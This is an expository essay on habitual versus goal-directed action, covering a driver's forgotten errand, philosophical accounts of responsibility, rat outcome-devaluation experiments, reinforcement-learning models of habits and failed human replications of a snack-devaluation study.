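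The study set a loose test for intention by asking whether people had a plan or a goal to do what they were doing. On an ordinary day the man could truthfully say yes because he generally means to go home after work, even if he hadn't thought about it that day. The study may also have missed many of the smallest habits, since people finish locking a door or switching on a light before they can answer a text message. The participants were volunteers, 71% of them women, and the study covered only one week of their lives.

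### Crediting moods instead of habits

A more basic problem is that people often don't know why they did something, as the psychologists Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood found in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, an article from Wood's university, the coffee drinkers in the study said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in prompting them to drink coffee. But when they then recorded their tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week, habit turned out to be just as strong an influence as tiredness.

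The coffee study could only observe habits that people already had, so in their experiment on helping, Mazar and Wood created one. Participants recalled a positive, negative or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. They were then asked whether they would help by doing extra trials, and answered by pressing one of the keys. People who had practised the key that now meant "no" refused more often than people who had practised both keys equally. Yet participants were more inclined to explain their answers by mood than by habit. Offering them money for accurate explanations did not remove this bias, and participants made the same mistake about other people.

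The experiment is better evidence than the coffee study that habit affected what people did, because the researchers controlled the practice. But pressing a key after a few minutes' training is very different from driving a route someone has taken for years, and refusing to do some extra trials may not matter much to the person refusing.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* offers a possible explanation of the bias. Planning often takes conscious attention, so people notice when it affects what they do, whereas a habit can determine what they do without their noticing. If the bias also affected the participants in the text-message study, they probably overstated how often they acted on intentions and understated how often they acted from habit. It is hard to say by how much, because people may be better at reporting how automatic an act feels at the time than at judging what usually causes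 it.

### Slips of action

Psychologists call it an action slip when someone means to turn right but goes straight on. In their 2021 review, Wood and colleagues cite research that found people make about six or seven slips a week, many of them because an old habit takes over when they intend to do something else. They give the example of a professor who walks up to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it has recently closed for renovations, and heads for another door when he realises his mistake. After the UK banned smoking in public places, some habitual smokers reported similar slips, such as starting to light a cigarette in the pub.

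Slips like these must be only a small part of the 17% of behaviours that were habitual but not intended. The participants answered about 36 messages each, so 17% comes to about six behaviours per person. If all six had been slips, the messages would have had to coincide with nearly every slip a typical person makes in a week, even though they sampled only a few moments of each day. Most of the 17% were probably things people did without any particular plan, such as glancing at a phone, rather than things they did in place of what they had intended.

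Psychologists disagree about what causes slips. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that specific goals drive all human action, including habits. On their view, the professor still had the goal of using the old entrance, and it overrode his goal of using a different one. This explanation seems to fit the driver better than the professor, because the driver did want to get home, whereas the professor had little reason to want to use a closed door. But the driver could also have got home by way of the pharmacy, so wanting to get home does not explain why he took his usual route.

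Wood and colleagues object that nobody could disprove the view that goals drive everything, because its defenders can always suggest another untested goal. They hold that familiar surroundings bring the usual response to mind directly. In a study they cite, students who had transferred to a new university kept up their exercise habits regardless of their intentions if they could exercise in a similar setting, such as an indoor track. When the setting had changed, only students with strong intentions to exercise continued. The change of setting did not seem to have altered what the students wanted, so it is hard to explain the result by a hidden goal. If Wood and colleagues are right, roadworks at the lights might have prevented the man's mistake by making the junction look unfamiliar.

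Present intentions can also override habits when surroundings stay the same. In another study described in the review, people wore activity monitors for two weeks. Those with stronger exercise habits were more active on days when their intentions to exercise were weak, but habit strength did not predict activity on days when intentions were strong. The man's trouble was slightly different, because his intention to collect the prescription may have been strong when he made the promise, but he was not thinking about it at the lights.

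Being tired may have made the slip a little more likely. McLaurin and colleagues found that people acted more habitually when they were sleepier than usual, but changes in sleepiness accounted for only 2% of the variation in how habitually they acted.

### Was it his own doing?

Pollard defines habitual actions as behaviour that is repeated, automatic and the agent's responsibility. Drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's work, he judges responsibility by whether it would make sense to resent or thank the person for what they did. A British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left is to blame, even though he does so from habit. A nervous tic may be annoying, but it makes no sense to resent someone for it. If a person cannot do anything about a repeated behaviour, Pollard classes it as a compulsion, not an action.

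By this test, both of the man's journeys are his own. His passengers can thank him for getting them home on an ordinary day, and whoever needed the prescription can be annoyed with him on the Thursday. "I always go that way" would explain his mistake without excusing it. Pollard thinks this is because people can decide against a habit on a particular occasion, and he gives the example of deciding not to take the usual way to work.

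It is less clear that the man could have made that decision at the lights. He was certainly able to turn the wheel, but nothing there reminded him that he had a reason to. In Calais, the oncoming traffic would soon alert a driver to his mistake. Pollard says that people become more aware of a habitual act when something unexpected happens or when they choose to, and on the Thursday neither happened. Pollard could reply that people can also do something about the habit itself. For example, the man could have stuck a note to his dashboard. But then he is to blame at least partly for something he failed to do before he set off.

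John Fischer and Mark Ravizza raise a different objection. They argue that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In their example, Sally steers her car to the right while a driving instructor sits at a second set of controls. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have made the car turn right. Sally still seems responsible for the turn, so they conclude that responsibility depends on how she actually guides the car. This threatens Pollard's account in particular, because his account relies on the power to do otherwise.

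Pollard gives several replies. Steering carefully involves being ready to make corrections, so Sally's guidance cannot be separated from the power to act differently. The instructor also seems to deserve some of the credit for the turn. And someone with an instructor waiting to take over is not in the normal circumstances in which habits operate. This last reply is weak, since a learner who drove with the same silent instructor every day could surely form a habit of taking a certain turn. The first reply is better, although it helps the man less on the Thursday, when he was steering carefully but not paying attention to where he was going.

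Owens regards habitual acts as intentional even though no judgement of what is best at the time governs them, as with Chris on the beach. This fits the Thursday rather well, since the man judged in the morning that he should go to the pharmacy, and this judgement had no effect on what he did at the lights. For Owens, he was still free as long as he could reconsider the habit itself. It is probably a good habit, and one missed errand would be a poor reason to give it up.

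So Owens can treat the ordinary day and the Thursday alike. This lets him explain why the man need not disown his habit just because it once took him the wrong way. The drawback is that the man's ability to assess his habits in general does not obviously answer the person waiting for the prescription, who may agree that the habit is sensible but is complaining about what the man did on the Thursday.

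Annemarie Kalis and Dawa Ometto, in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (2021), focus more on whether people act from habit for reasons. Pollard argues that they often don't, although he thinks their actions can still be rational. Kalis and Ometto believe habits seem to exclude reasons only because philosophers assume that acting for a reason requires a mental state that causes the act. They appeal instead to Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge. If someone asked the man on an ordinary day why he was going straight on, he could answer immediately that he was going home. He would be acting for a reason even if he hadn't thought about it until then.

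If someone had asked him just after the lights on the Thursday what he was doing, he might have said that he was going home. In that case, he had forgotten the errand and was driving home intentionally and for a reason. He was not intentionally missing the pharmacy, because he did not know that he was missing it. But he might instead have said, "I'm going to the pharmacy," and then realised that he was on the wrong road. In that case, going straight on was a mistake in carrying out his intention, like spooning Darjeeling into the pot when he meant to make Irish Breakfast tea. A passenger could not have told these cases apart by watching him drive.

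Mazar and Wood show that people's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, which at first seems to undermine this approach. An Anscombean can reply that "I'm going home" states the man's aim, not a theory about what caused him to go straight on. This reply is reasonable if his answer guides what he does next, for example if he would take another road home if the usual one were closed. It is less convincing if he thinks of the answer only because someone has asked.

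Christoph Lumer's *Automatic Actions* (2017) defends intentional causalism, a version of the causal theory of action based on intentions. Lumer accepts that much of what people do is automatic, with no intention at the time that starts and sustains it. But he argues that most automatic behaviour, including habitual behaviour, still qualifies as intentional action. It can qualify, for example, through an intention the agent formed earlier. Someone who decides in advance to do something when a certain situation arises may later do it without deciding again.

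The causal theorist can easily explain the ordinary day, at least if the man once chose his route. His old decision led to the habit, and the habit now makes him act on it. But on the Thursday, he had decided that morning to turn right. If an act is intentional because an earlier intention produced it, then he went straight on intentionally, despite that morning's decision. A causal theorist could avoid this result by requiring that the agent has not since changed his mind. But then whether the man acted intentionally at the lights would depend on an intention that had no effect on what he did there.

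The account is also harder to apply if the man never chose his route. Pollard points out that people can acquire habits deliberately, as when someone trains himself to get up at seven, or by repeating something without meaning to make a habit of it, as he did with watching television in the evening. Perhaps the man followed a colleague's car home in his first week and kept going that way. He would still have intended to get home each time, but he would never have intended to make this his regular route.

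Others think that people's ownership of an act depends on how they understand themselves over time, including how they respond afterwards to what they have done. On this view, the moment of action and what came before it are not enough to settle whether the act is someone's own. On ordinary days, the man's route fits his understanding of his life, as part of going home to his family. After the Thursday, he might apologise, drive back to the pharmacy and start leaving himself notes. He would then be treating the slip as something he did and has to put right, although he would not say that it expressed what he wanted.

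This view takes account of patterns that appear only over many journeys. If the man forgets errands only when they are for his brother, he may realise that he resents doing them, and his slips will then look less like accidents. But he could easily be wrong. The participants in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* blamed their moods for refusals that depended more on which key they had practised. The man might likewise blame resentment for a mistake he made only because his brother's errands all start with a right turn at those lights.

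## A rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants

The driver may be wrong about why he went straight on, and nobody can repeat his Thursday drive with different wishes to check. Psychologists can do something close to that with rats, using a test called outcome devaluation. They make a rat stop wanting a food, then see whether it still presses the lever that used to produce that food. Much of the evidence that habits differ in kind from goal-directed actions comes from this test.

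The test bears on an old disagreement between the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman (Drummond and Niv, 2024). Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response. A rat that has found food after pressing a lever comes to press when it sees the lever, and its pressing no longer depends on the food. Tolman thought that rats learn what their actions lead to, so a rat presses because it expects food and wants it. Both theories predict that the rat will press as long as the food is worth having. But if the rat stops wanting the food, or if pressing stops producing it, Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will press less, and Thorndike's that it will keep pressing.

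### The experiment

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever that drops a pellet into a recess called the food magazine, and to put its head into the magazine to eat. Then, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted. The experimenter either lets the rat eat pellets and makes it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until it refuses them, or lets it eat its fill of them just before the test. Control rats get a harmless injection or fill up on a different food. Each rat then goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses for a few minutes while no food arrives.

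The experimenter withholds food because the rat could learn from it. If a press produced a pellet, a rat pressing purely from habit would taste it, find it unpleasant and gradually press less. The rat would then seem to have been acting on its knowledge of the food from the start. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed about as often as control rats when no pellets came, but less often than the controls when presses produced pellets again.

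Rats also press less when no food comes, whether or not they still like the food, so the number of presses means little without the control group.

De Houwer's warning about weak manipulations also applies to this test, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts actions that used to earn it. Feeding to satiety tended to leave these actions unchanged, but strong and complete devaluation disrupted them substantially. Researchers therefore check how much of the food the animals will still eat.

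### Short and long training

The best-known result comes from experiments that Adams published in 1982. Rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets by pressing a lever, and Adams then paired the pellets with illness. In a test without food, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than control rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with 500 pressed about as much as their controls. Practice seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

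Adams's colleague Anthony Dickinson concluded in 1985 that a rat's knowledge of what pressing the lever brings does seem to control its pressing. But the lecture slides *minor action puzzle* also quote his later recollection that some pressing continued after the food was devalued, and that he and his colleagues suspected this pressing was habitual. The same rat may therefore press partly for the food and partly from habit.

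*Actions and Habits* (2018), by Dickinson and Omar Perez, sets out the two criteria in Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action. The desire criterion is that the behaviour depends on how much the animal now wants the outcome. The belief criterion is that it depends on the animal's belief that the action causes the outcome. Habits do not meet both criteria.

Devaluation tests for desire, but a rat could pass the test without believing that pressing produces food. Animals often approach things they associate with food, so a rat might lose interest in a lever because it has lost interest in the food. To rule this out, Dickinson and others trained rats in 1996 to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. Both actions involve the same pole, so if devaluing one food reduces pushes in the direction that produced it, the rat must have learned something about the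 act. Researchers can also test whether a rat believes pressing produces food by delivering food whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat should then press less, although it wants the food just as much.

Dickinson doubted that the amount of training itself made Adams's rats insensitive. A rat that is still learning varies how fast it presses, and gets more food when it presses faster. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences any connection between how fast it presses and how much it eats. He pointed out that even brief training can produce insensitivity if pressing faster earns the rat little extra food.

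Later experiments also suggest that the number of presses does not by itself determine whether rats become insensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats worked for alcohol on a schedule that rewarded about one press in three. As a group they were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some individuals had become less sensitive and others more. This fits Dickinson's explanation, because faster pressing always earns more on that schedule. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, which gave the rats a clear cue to press. Those rats were sensitive after one session and insensitive after six.

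*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports a shift in the opposite direction. The rats' pressing was insensitive to the food's value early in training and became sensitive only after 15 further sessions. Food became available at random intervals averaging a minute, so pressing faster earned them little extra food. Dickinson can explain why they were insensitive at first, but not why this changed. Long training can make a rat's pressing insensitive to the food's value, but it does not always do so. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports that researchers have also struggled to produce Adams's shift in people.

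### Cached values and search

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan explained these results with two methods from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can use rewards to learn which actions to choose.

One method stores a single number for each act in each situation, an estimate of how much reward the act will eventually bring. This number is a cached value. In the simplest version, the agent updates it after every press by the rule

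Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the cached value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which shows how much better or worse the result was than expected. Suppose that Q starts at 0, a pellet counts as a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. The first rewarded press raises Q to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After n rewarded presses Q is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which comes to 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50.

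The other method is search, in which the agent stores what it has learned about the consequences of its actions and works out how much each action is worth when it needs to choose. Pressing the lever makes a pellet drop, and the rat can then go to the magazine and eat it. If this always happens and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 1.

Now the experimenter makes the pellets worthless. Search gives pressing a value of 0 before the rat touches the lever again, because pressing is certain to produce a pellet and the pellet is now worth 0. The cached value stays at 0.995 because it is stored without any link to the pellets. It falls only as the rat presses and gets nothing, and after 10 unrewarded presses it is still about 0.35 (0.995 × 0.9¹⁰).

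The same arithmetic shows why delivering food during the test would be a problem. The control rats' cached value would stay at 0.995, because they still like the pellets, while the averse rats' value would fall to about 0.35 within 10 presses. The groups would soon behave differently even if no rat was using search. Without food, the cached value falls equally fast in both groups, so it cannot produce a difference between them.

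But the rule does not explain why Adams's two groups differed. After 10 rewarded presses the cached value is 0.65, and devaluing the food does not change that number either. Practice makes the cached value a better estimate of past rewards, but it cannot reduce a sensitivity to devaluation that was never there. We still need to explain why a rat relies on search early in training and on cached values later.

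### Choosing between the two

Daw and colleagues proposed that an animal acts on whichever estimate is more certain. They meant certainty about an act's true value, which an animal can have even when the reward depends on chance. For example, a rat that has learned that exactly half its presses produce a pellet can be sure what pressing is worth, even though it cannot predict which ones will.

Both estimates start out uncertain, but search improves faster because it can use the whole sequence after a single success. The rat has to press the lever and then enter the magazine, and with the caching method, it learns the value of pressing from the cached value of entering. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of entering to 0.1 but leaves the value of pressing at 0, because entering had no value yet when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the value of pressing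 rises to only 0.01.

But practice does not remove all the error from search. An animal cannot follow up every possible consequence, and each further step it works out adds some error, whereas looking up a cached value adds hardly any. After enough training, the cached value of pressing therefore becomes more certain than the value estimated by search, and devaluation no longer affects the rat's choice.

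In simulations of 100 rewarded trials, the animal switched from search to cached values for pressing the lever but not for entering the magazine, which is only one step from the food. It also didn't switch when it could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because its experience was spread more thinly over the two acts. Real rats with two acts and two foods do stay sensitive to changes in a food's value after long training. The evidence about the magazine is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when they combined the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

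The model was meant to explain known results, so its success with them is only moderate evidence for it. But it also makes at least one new prediction. Rats sometimes reduce an activity only after they have tasted the devalued food. The usual explanation is that they have to learn by tasting that the food is now bad. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the estimate from search more certain, so that it overrides the cached value. If so, rats that cannot use cached values should reduce the activity without tasting the food first.

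Brain lesions give better evidence that two processes are involved. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, learn to press fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes rats insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training. Both results would be hard to explain if a habit were just a goal-directed action done with less attention.

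Later theories give more weight to what an animal loses by searching. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray argue that an animal should search only if it expects to gain more from a better choice than it could earn in the time searching takes. Suppose a rat earns a pellet every ten seconds on average and needs two seconds to think ahead. In that time it could earn a fifth of a pellet. Once the rat has little doubt that pressing is its best option, thinking ahead will rarely gain it that much.

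Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), make a similar proposal about people. Much of their evidence comes from a game in which players choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. If one of these unusual trips ends in a reward, a player relying on cached values will tend to choose the same ship again, while a player who plans will switch to the other ship because it is more likely to reach that planet. Most people's choices mix the two strategies. When players also had to keep two numbers in mind, they showed almost no sign of planning.

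Kool and colleagues conclude that people plan when the extra reward is worth the mental effort. The experiment with the numbers fits this, but it also fits the simpler view that people plan whenever they have enough working memory free. The game is a poor way to decide between these views because players who plan more don't win more, so there is no extra reward to weigh against the effort.

All these theories raise the question of what does the comparing. Eder and Dignath object to theories in which habits run by default until a controller steps in, because something would then have to control the controller. Aguilar raised much the same problem about Bishop's servosystem. Eder and Dignath think a theory based on the expected value of control can avoid this problem by relying on simple local computations. Comparing two levels of uncertainty, as Daw and colleagues suggest, seems simple enough.

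Working out whether search is worthwhile looks harder, since an animal would seemingly have to search to find out what it would gain. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps track of how well planning and habit have each worked in the past. That would avoid the regress, but the animal's present direction would then start from past effort, because whether it thinks ahead would depend on something like a cached value.

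### Habits without rewards

A cached value is an odd way to represent a habit. Psychologists have traditionally thought of a habit as something a situation triggers directly, yet on the caching account the rat still presses because it rates pressing highly. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, remove the rating. In their model, a habit grows stronger simply because the animal repeats the act. In its simplest form, the rule is

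H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit of doing a certain act in a certain situation. The term a is 1 if the animal has just done that act there, and 0 if it has done something else. The rule has the same form as the rule for cached values, but it contains no reward. With α at 0.1, the habit reaches a strength of 0.995 after 50 presses, whether every press earned a pellet or only half of them did. A cached value would settle at around 0.5 if half the presses paid.

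The rat must have some other reason to start pressing, and in the model a goal-directed system provides it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, explain that the habit system strengthens whatever the animal does often, including acts in pursuit of a goal. They simulated an agent that could choose between two acts. One was rewarded half the time and the other never, until the rewards switched after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favoured the newly rewarded act. The habit system kept favouring the old act until the agent had been choosing the new one fairly consistently. Rafal Bogacz describes a related model in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020), in which the habit system learns to copy the choices of the goal-directed system.

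The table applies the three methods to the rat, assuming that it already knows each press brings a pellet when it uses search.

| | Value of pressing by search | Cached value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 rewarded presses | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After 50 rewarded presses | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| When the pellets become worthless | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| After 10 more presses without food | 0 | 0.35 | 0.998 |

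The devaluation test cannot distinguish a cached value from a value-free habit, because making the pellets worthless changes neither the cached value nor the strength of the habit. The two differ when the rat keeps pressing without reward, because the cached value falls while the habit gets stronger with each press. A rat with only a value-free habit would therefore never stop. Real rats do stop, but this does not refute the value-free model, because their goal-directed system could be stopping them.

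Better evidence comes from Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They trained mice to go to one side after hearing mostly low tones and to the other after hearing mostly high ones. They also measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, in the tail of the striatum, where it rose when a mouse moved to the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew when the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise, but did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

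Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how predictable that action was. This corresponds to a − H in the rule for habits. When they stimulated dopamine in this region as mice moved to one side, the mice became more likely to choose that side. Stimulating the ventral striatum, where dopamine did respond to rewards, had no such effect. The results show that mice have a way of learning from repetition alone, but not that this is what keeps an overtrained rat pressing a lever. Greenstreet and colleagues also found that action prediction errors could support reward-guided learning only alongside learning from reward.

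Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, reanalysed these recordings and found that action prediction errors fitted them better than reward prediction errors did. Action prediction errors also best explained how most participants behaved in a human experiment.

Balleine and Dezfouli argue against value-free habits in *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019). In an experiment they cite, rats learned two sequences of actions, each for a different reward. Devaluing a reward did not affect the single responses in a sequence, which therefore looked habitual. But the rats performed the whole sequence less often if it led to the devalued reward, which should not have happened if the sequence were itself a value-free habit. Defenders of value-free habits could reply that the rat chose the sequence for its reward and then carried out the steps by habit, like the tea drinker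 who doesn't need to think about the teabag. But this reply accepts much of Balleine and Dezfouli's view that habits often work inside goal-directed actions instead of competing with them.

### Are there only two systems?

Miller and Ludvig's chapter also argues that the usual division into two systems puts cached values in the wrong system. In brain studies, cached values and search tend to involve overlapping regions, most of which also matter for goal-directed behaviour. The chapter therefore treats both as parts of a goal-directed system, separate from habits that don't depend on value. It also suggests that goal-directed choice can involve more or less looking ahead, with no sharp line between planning and not planning.

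Daw and colleagues noted that an agent can search a few steps ahead and then use cached values for the rest. An overtrained rat might foresee that pressing the lever will drop a pellet into the magazine, and then rely on the high cached value of going to the magazine when there is a pellet in it. Its pressing would be insensitive to devaluation, even though the rat had looked ahead to the food.

An animal could also pass the test without searching through the steps that follow an act. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a method, the successor representation, that stores how often an act leads to each later situation, separately from what each situation is worth. A rat using it would have stored a number showing that pressing nearly always leads to a pellet. When pellets became worthless, it would multiply that number by 0 and stop pressing. It would go wrong only if the steps themselves changed,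 for example if the pellets started dropping somewhere else.

Search can also change cached values in advance. Dolan and Dayan, in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), discuss the possibility that an animal uses its model of the world to generate examples that update its cached values. A rat resting in its cage could lower its cached value of pressing the lever this way. Kool and colleagues also point out that habits can serve planning, as when someone habitually checks traffic reports before choosing a route home.

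### What the rat has learned and what it can control

A rat that stops pressing relies on past effort in training as much as a rat that carries on. To work out that pressing is now pointless, it has to remember that pressing brings pellets. It combines that memory with what the pellets are worth to it now, whereas the rat that carries on uses a learned estimate or tendency that doesn't take the pellets into account.

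An overtrained rat may still know what the lever is for. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which disabling another part of the prefrontal cortex, the infralimbic cortex, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. The rats must have kept the knowledge through the long training, even though it had stopped affecting whether they pressed.

This makes it harder to say whether the rat controls its pressing in the sense that interested Frankfurt. Its dislike of the pellets did not stop it in the test, but something else, such as the sight of a cat, probably would have. A capacity theorist would want to know whether the rat could have stopped because of the pellets, and the infralimbic experiments don't settle that. They show that the rat's brain contained the information it needed, but a rat that can use this information only after an experimenter intervenes in its brain may not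 have been able to stop for that reason before. Hendrickx would ask what influences the movement while it happens, and counting presses provides little evidence about that. A rat that presses from habit may still shift its weight or use the other paw if the lever sticks.

The experiments on the magazine suggest that control can also differ between parts of a routine. Even after long training, devaluing the food seems to make rats less inclined to go to the magazine, although they press the lever as much as before. If that result holds up, a rat may press the lever from habit but not check whether any food has come.

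## Practised key presses: whether training makes people insensitive to goals

Rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and people who have practised pressing a key for long enough might do the same. In 2009, *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, reported the first experiment to find this effect of training in people. The experiment adapted the rat procedure for 32 people who liked chocolate and corn chips.

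The participants fasted for at least six hours, then lay in a brain scanner and looked at abstract images. One image meant a certain key could earn M&Ms, another meant a different key could earn corn chips, and a third meant they should rest. They could press as often as they liked. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press collected it. Half the participants trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half for twelve sessions over three days.

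Each person then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for that snack but kept pressing for the other, while the three-day group kept pressing for both. The two groups' ratings of the eaten snack had fallen by similar amounts, so the three-day group did not seem to like it any better. The analysis left out one unusual participant from the three-day group, but including that person did not change the result.

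### Attempts to repeat the result

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits by training people for longer. In one experiment, students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep protecting that wrist than students who had practised twice.

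The last two experiments repeated the snack study, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average during training, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group. The gap was wider in Amsterdam. But in both cities, people pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, and the three-day group was no less likely to do so than the one-day group.

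De Wit and colleagues also learned of a detail missing from the original article. Tricomi's participants were told only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group took the test soon after hearing this, and the three-day group took it two days later. In New York and Amsterdam, the researchers repeated the instruction every day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the timing of the instruction made little difference, but it is another possible reason why the original groups behaved differently.

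Four laboratories then ran the experiment outside the scanner with more than 300 people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty were among the researchers. The laboratories preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data. In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* that training had no significant effect at any site. When they combined their data with those from the original study and de Wit's two replications, devaluation had a slightly smaller effect after long training, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

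Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2009 study inside a scanner to test whether the scanner's noise and stress might have made the original participants rely more on habit. Their paper, *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, included 123 people, about four times the original number. They expected to reproduce the effect but did not.

### Could one day be enough?

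Pool's and Gera's teams looked at individuals and concluded that these failures don't show that the participants were pursuing goals all along. They scored each person on how much more they cut back on the devalued snack than on the other one. Someone who slowed from two presses a second to one for the devalued snack but kept the same pace for the other would score 1, and someone who slowed equally for both would score 0.

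In both studies, a statistical analysis sorted people into two clusters, and most people were in the cluster with scores near 0. Gera and colleagues concluded that a few people had produced the average effect of devaluation, while most people in both training groups had responded out of habit. If one day of training gave most people a habit, two more days could not change much.

Pool and colleagues also found signs that people who reported a lot of anxiety and worry formed habits after moderate training, while those who reported little did so only after long training. But this analysis was exploratory, and Gera and colleagues found only a weak trend in the same direction.

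Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reject the idea that habits can form after one day of training. They argue that a habit formed in one day should still get stronger over three, and that a good test should detect the difference. They add that a brain that formed rigid habits so quickly would often form them in situations that were about to change. The first argument is reasonable, but Dickinson's explanation of why some rats become insensitive so quickly makes habits after one day seem less strange. As with those rats, pressing faster in the snack task earned little extra, because a reward became available only about every ten seconds.

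Their own explanation is that many participants still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat what they earned during the test, and someone who is full of M&Ms may want more in the evening. Others might have pressed because they were bored or thought the researchers wanted them to earn as much as possible. De Houwer and others had raised this kind of doubt in 2018.

Research on stress supports the suspicion. An earlier study found that stressed people were more likely to keep responding for a food they had filled up on. When Buabang and colleagues made the food taste bad instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it.

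*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* included the snack task but left out the longer training, on the assumption that a day was enough to create a habit. If Vázquez-Millán and colleagues are right, the task may not have measured habit.

### Gold that costs money

To make sure that people no longer wanted the reward, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food. Undergraduates in Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added the same amount to a payment of up to €15. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 who finished because they could not say which image went with which reward. Of the rest, 55 trained for one day and 52 trained for three days, which gave them six times as much practice. Participants then read that, because of a crisis, one of the rewards, such as gold, would now reduce their payment. The test began immediately, with no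 further rewards.

Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money, and the effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed cluster, but they again found two. This time, 71 people were in the sensitive cluster and only 36 in the other. Even in the group of 36, most people scored above 0, and the group averaged about the same as the sensitive clusters in the earlier studies.

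More practice also seemed to make people more sensitive to the change. After one day, 31 of the 55 participants (56%) were in the sensitive cluster, compared with 40 of the 52 (77%) after three days. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the longer-trained group knew the task better and so found the announcement less confusing. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone's responses had already become habitual on the first day.

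The clusters may be misleading. Some people who never pressed for the devalued reward during the test still ended up in the insensitive cluster, because they had pressed so little during training that they could hardly cut back. Calling these people habitual would be a mistake.

After the announcement, people in the less sensitive cluster rated the reward as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. The researchers also reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera's studies, and again found that people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, cut back less. Changes in hunger made no clear difference.

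These correlations support the explanation but are too weak to establish it. They ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, so differences in liking accounted for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in how people responded to devaluation. The true relationship could be stronger because ratings are imprecise, but the reanalysis does not show that most people who kept pressing in the earlier studies wanted the snack.

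Another problem is that the switch to money gave people a stronger reason to stop themselves, because unwanted gold cost them money, whereas an unwanted corn chip does no harm. Fewer people may have persisted because they had no habit, or because they had one and tried harder to resist it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether training created habits, because people had plenty of time to override them. The experiment also had no comparison group that earned food.

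### When pressing stops paying

Researchers can also test people's beliefs, as they do with rats, by changing what the act brings about while leaving the reward unchanged. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind, with 50, 57 and 147 students.

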